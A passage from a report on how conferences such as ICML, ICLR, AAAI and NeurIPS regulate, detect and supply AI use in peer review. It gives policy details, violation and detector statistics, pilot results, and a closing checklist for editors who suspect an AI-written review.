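Using AI only to polish a review's wording should not change how well the review reflects whether the paper is correct, because the judgement is still the reviewer's. A rule that allows only polishing also forbids the AI use most likely to make reviews more accurate, which is checking a proof or a calculation. ACL Rolling Review permits tools that help check proofs, so organisers can allow this without letting a model write the verdict.

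### Letting authors and reviewers choose

In 2026, ICML replaced its ban with two policies. The conservative policy prohibited AI at every stage, apart from ordinary spelling checkers and web search. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, provided the service did not train on the data. Reviewers could not ask the model to judge the paper, find its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the aims are to keep human assessment central, accept that reviewers already work with AI, and respect authors who do not want their papers given to a model.

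Authors could require the conservative policy or accept either. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that authors who required the ban and also served as reviewers had to be willing to follow it themselves, so they could not demand a restriction they would not accept.

Authors required the ban for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%). Of the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% accepted either. The system worked because half of the reviewers accepted either policy, since the 2,726 who preferred the ban could not have reviewed all 7,041 papers alone. At a little over five reviews each, they would have written about 14,000 reviews, while the papers needed almost 27,000, at 3.8 each.

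Some reviewers broke ICML's ban on using language models, even though no one who had strongly preferred the permissive policy worked under the ban. In a survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model. Agarwal and colleagues report that the hidden mark in ICML's papers exposed violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also deleted all reviews by the 51 people who had used a model in more than half of theirs, and removed those people from the reviewer pool.

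ICML imposed the harsher penalty on the reviewers' own submissions. It required one qualified author per paper to be nominated as a reviewer, in return for the reviews the paper would receive. Of the 506 people caught, 398 had been nominated this way, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers they were nominated for, about 2% of all submissions. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference may also give the names of people who violate its ethical standards to other conferences and journals that ask.

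These rejections probably deterred some people but left most violations unpunished. Roughly 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If 22.5% of the reviewers who weren't caught had used a model, about 2,900 people broke the rule in total and ICML caught one in six. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong also had their papers rejected, and area chairs had to find replacement reviewers.

Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the deleted reviews. Those reviews were under 1% of the total, so removing them could hardly change how closely evaluation tracks the truth. The rejected papers may have been as sound as any others.

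In the survey, reviewers blamed inappropriate AI use on their workload and on unclear limits. Respondents therefore proposed assigning fewer papers to each reviewer, matching papers better to reviewers' expertise, and giving concrete examples of permitted and forbidden prompts.

The rules were even less clear to area chairs. Kim and colleagues write that ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on AI, but ICML's instructions for area chairs prohibit generative AI in their work "in any form". Among the area chairs who had not used a model and explained why, 30.5% gave reasons related to policy, including uncertainty about whether it was allowed.

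The survey also asked people whether their preferred policy would change if reviewers did not fully comply with it. Of the 723 who answered in their own words, 315 said it would not and 29 said it would. Some of those 29 wanted a total ban because they thought any permitted use would expand, while others wanted few restrictions because they thought unenforceable ones punish only honest reviewers.

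### Requiring disclosure and holding reviewers responsible

For 2026, ICLR let people use AI if they disclosed it and held them responsible for whatever they submitted. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to check. The organisers would act against a paper only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. They asked authors who had received poor-quality reviews to send the evidence confidentially to area chairs.

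ICLR's organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs considered this along with other signs of poor quality, such as extreme brevity. ICLR decided to remove reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews from future pools. Authors could appeal if it rejected their papers for invented references.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags, but by how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. ICLR did not name its detectors, but Saha and colleagues measured error rates on polished reviews of 3.1% for Pangram and 3.4% for GPTZero. At those rates, two detectors with independent errors would both wrongly flag about 0.1% of reviews, or 40 of 37,500. If they always wrongly flagged the same reviews, both would flag about 1,160. A flag only prompted an area chair to look, so an honest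 reviewer risked extra scrutiny but not an automatic penalty.

This approach is the closest to truth-coupling, since it holds people responsible for false statements rather than style. But it depends on somebody noticing the false statements. Software can check whether a reference exists, but an area chair has to read the paper to find that a criticism is wrong. ICLR's retrospective does not include how many reviews area chairs rejected as false or how many reviewers ICLR removed, so it is hard to tell how well this part worked.

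Holding reviewers responsible for their reviews also does not guarantee that they believe what they submit. In the ICML survey, 17.4% of reviewers who had used a model had doubts about at least a few of the substantive claims in their reviews. The other 82.6% said they stood behind all of them.

ICLR has made its disclosure rules much stricter for 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Senior area chairs and program chairs may see this material, but authors do not. A large mismatch between the original and the final review counts as misrepresentation, as does using AI to write the "original". The organisers may then reject all of the reviewer's papers.

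This rule solves part of the polishing problem. Honest reviewers who polish their text with AI will have disclosed it, and they can use their original text to clear themselves. If a detector flags a review that has no disclosure, the reviewer probably either broke the rule by using AI without disclosing it or wrote without AI and was wrongly flagged. Detectors wrongly flag unaided human writing much less often than polished text. Following the rule takes an honest reviewer a few minutes of copying and pasting. A dishonest reviewer can still invent an original or rewrite a model's criticisms by hand.

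The organisers could also compare the originals with the final reviews to measure directly how often models add criticisms that the reviewer never made, at least among people who disclose. That would help determine how many reviews labelled "AI" were polished, expanded or generated.

The quantum-information conference QIP has a similar but less strict rule for 2027. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* lets reviewers use AI as an aid if they evaluate the submission personally, independently verify any AI analysis they rely on, and disclose how and how much they used it. Reviewers could therefore use a model to check a proof, which a rule allowing AI only for polishing text would forbid.

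Authors also face new disclosure rules. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use in every 2027 paper, outside the page limit. Authors must report help with proofs, hypotheses, methods and the interpretation of results. The policy only recommends reporting help with drafting or readability. These priorities suit the goal of tying evaluation to truth, because an error in a proof matters more than AI help with the wording. But disclosure depends on honesty, and at the AACR's journals fewer than a quarter of the authors who used AI reported it.

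### Supplying official AI reviews

For each of 22,977 papers, the 2026 AAAI conference gave reviewers a review openly identified as AI-generated. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing these reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. A model could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. The system then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

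The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews were rated better on six, including identifying technical errors (0.67 points higher) and raising points that respondents had not considered (0.61). They were rated worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most common complaint in written comments was weak judgement of novelty and significance.

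These comparisons may overstate the quality of the AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may rate human reviews more harshly than committee members do, because the reviewers criticised their paper and could get it rejected. The preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members. Responding was also voluntary, which may have skewed the ratings.

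Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Of the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in papers from the previous year's conference and counted how many the system found. It caught 63.9% of 783 errors, compared with 42.9% for a single request to a model. For correctness errors, the rates were 76.4% and 61.1%. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, but the flaws were different, so the rates are not comparable. The AAAI test did not measure how often the system raised the same objections to the papers before the errors were added.

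An official AI review therefore seems able to make scores depend more on whether a paper is correct, but AAAI's pilot could not show that it did, because every paper received one and there was no comparison group. A conference could test the effect by taking papers that contain a planted error, showing committee members the AI review for a random half of them, and comparing the two halves' scores.

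Enforcement is simple because the conference generates the AI review. But reviewers can still use their own chatbots, and a human review that repeats the official AI review adds little. Honest reviewers also have to read a long document, and respondents complained about its length. Some also feared that authors would tailor their papers to the model.

Other venues are trying narrower uses of AI review. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing an AI reviewer to assess soundness. EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have answered the human reviewers, so the AI reviews cannot affect the human reviewers' scores. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents supported some kind of pilot, with 31.7% preferring an optional service for authors and 22.2% preferring reviews for every paper.

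### Rejecting papers for AI text

The 2026 position-paper track at NeurIPS required people to write the papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS rejected 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) without review, using Pangram scores and other information about the authors:

- The organisers rejected 77 papers that scored at least 90%.
- They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and whose authors' other submissions had raised suspicion, for example because an author already had another rejection of this kind.
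- They rejected 22 that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or not declared any use.

They required evidence that a further 123 papers, which scored between 80% and 90%, complied with the rule. The authors had until 15 June to supply a version history with a draft from before any AI editing, and to show that the model had added no new substance.

The organisers argue that AI-written text passes the work of verifying it to reviewers, so authors who use AI heavily should carry the burden of proof. Because their thresholds were cautious, the organisers probably rejected few papers written without AI. The harder cases involve authors who wrote the argument themselves and had a model rework the prose, particularly if they kept no early drafts. The 178 could not normally appeal. Two papers that both scored 85% could also receive different treatment because of their authors'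 other submissions.

The rule saves reviewers' time, since 178 papers with three reviews each would have needed 534 reviews. It does not directly improve truth-coupling, because the tests on mathematical proofs showed that AI wording and errors are largely unrelated. Rejecting papers for invented references takes more work per paper, but authors can dispute the evidence and anyone can check it.

### When an editor suspects an AI review

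An editor or area chair with one suspicious review can act without proving who wrote it.

1. **Check the claims against the paper.** Start with the two or three criticisms that drive the verdict. If the review calls an experiment missing, look for it, and search for any references that the review cites. Discount a false criticism whether a person or a model wrote it, and keep a correct one.
2. **Compare it with the other reviews.** If two reviews make the same points in the same order, do not count them as two independent opinions until you have checked those points yourself.
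3. **Treat a detector's label as a reason to look.** Run the whole review and not a single short answer, and use only a service that will not keep the text. NeurIPS obtained such an agreement from Pangram. An "AI" label may mean that the reviewer supplied the criticisms and a model wrote them out.
4. **Ask the reviewer.** Put a specific question first, such as which passage supports the main objection, and then ask how they used AI. Offer them the chance to send notes or an early draft. Someone who read the paper can usually defend the criticism or correct it.
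5. **Decide about the review before the reviewer.** If the main claims fail and the reviewer cannot support them, give the review no weight and find a replacement. Refer the reviewer for a penalty only if the venue's rule was clear and there is evidence beyond the detector's label.
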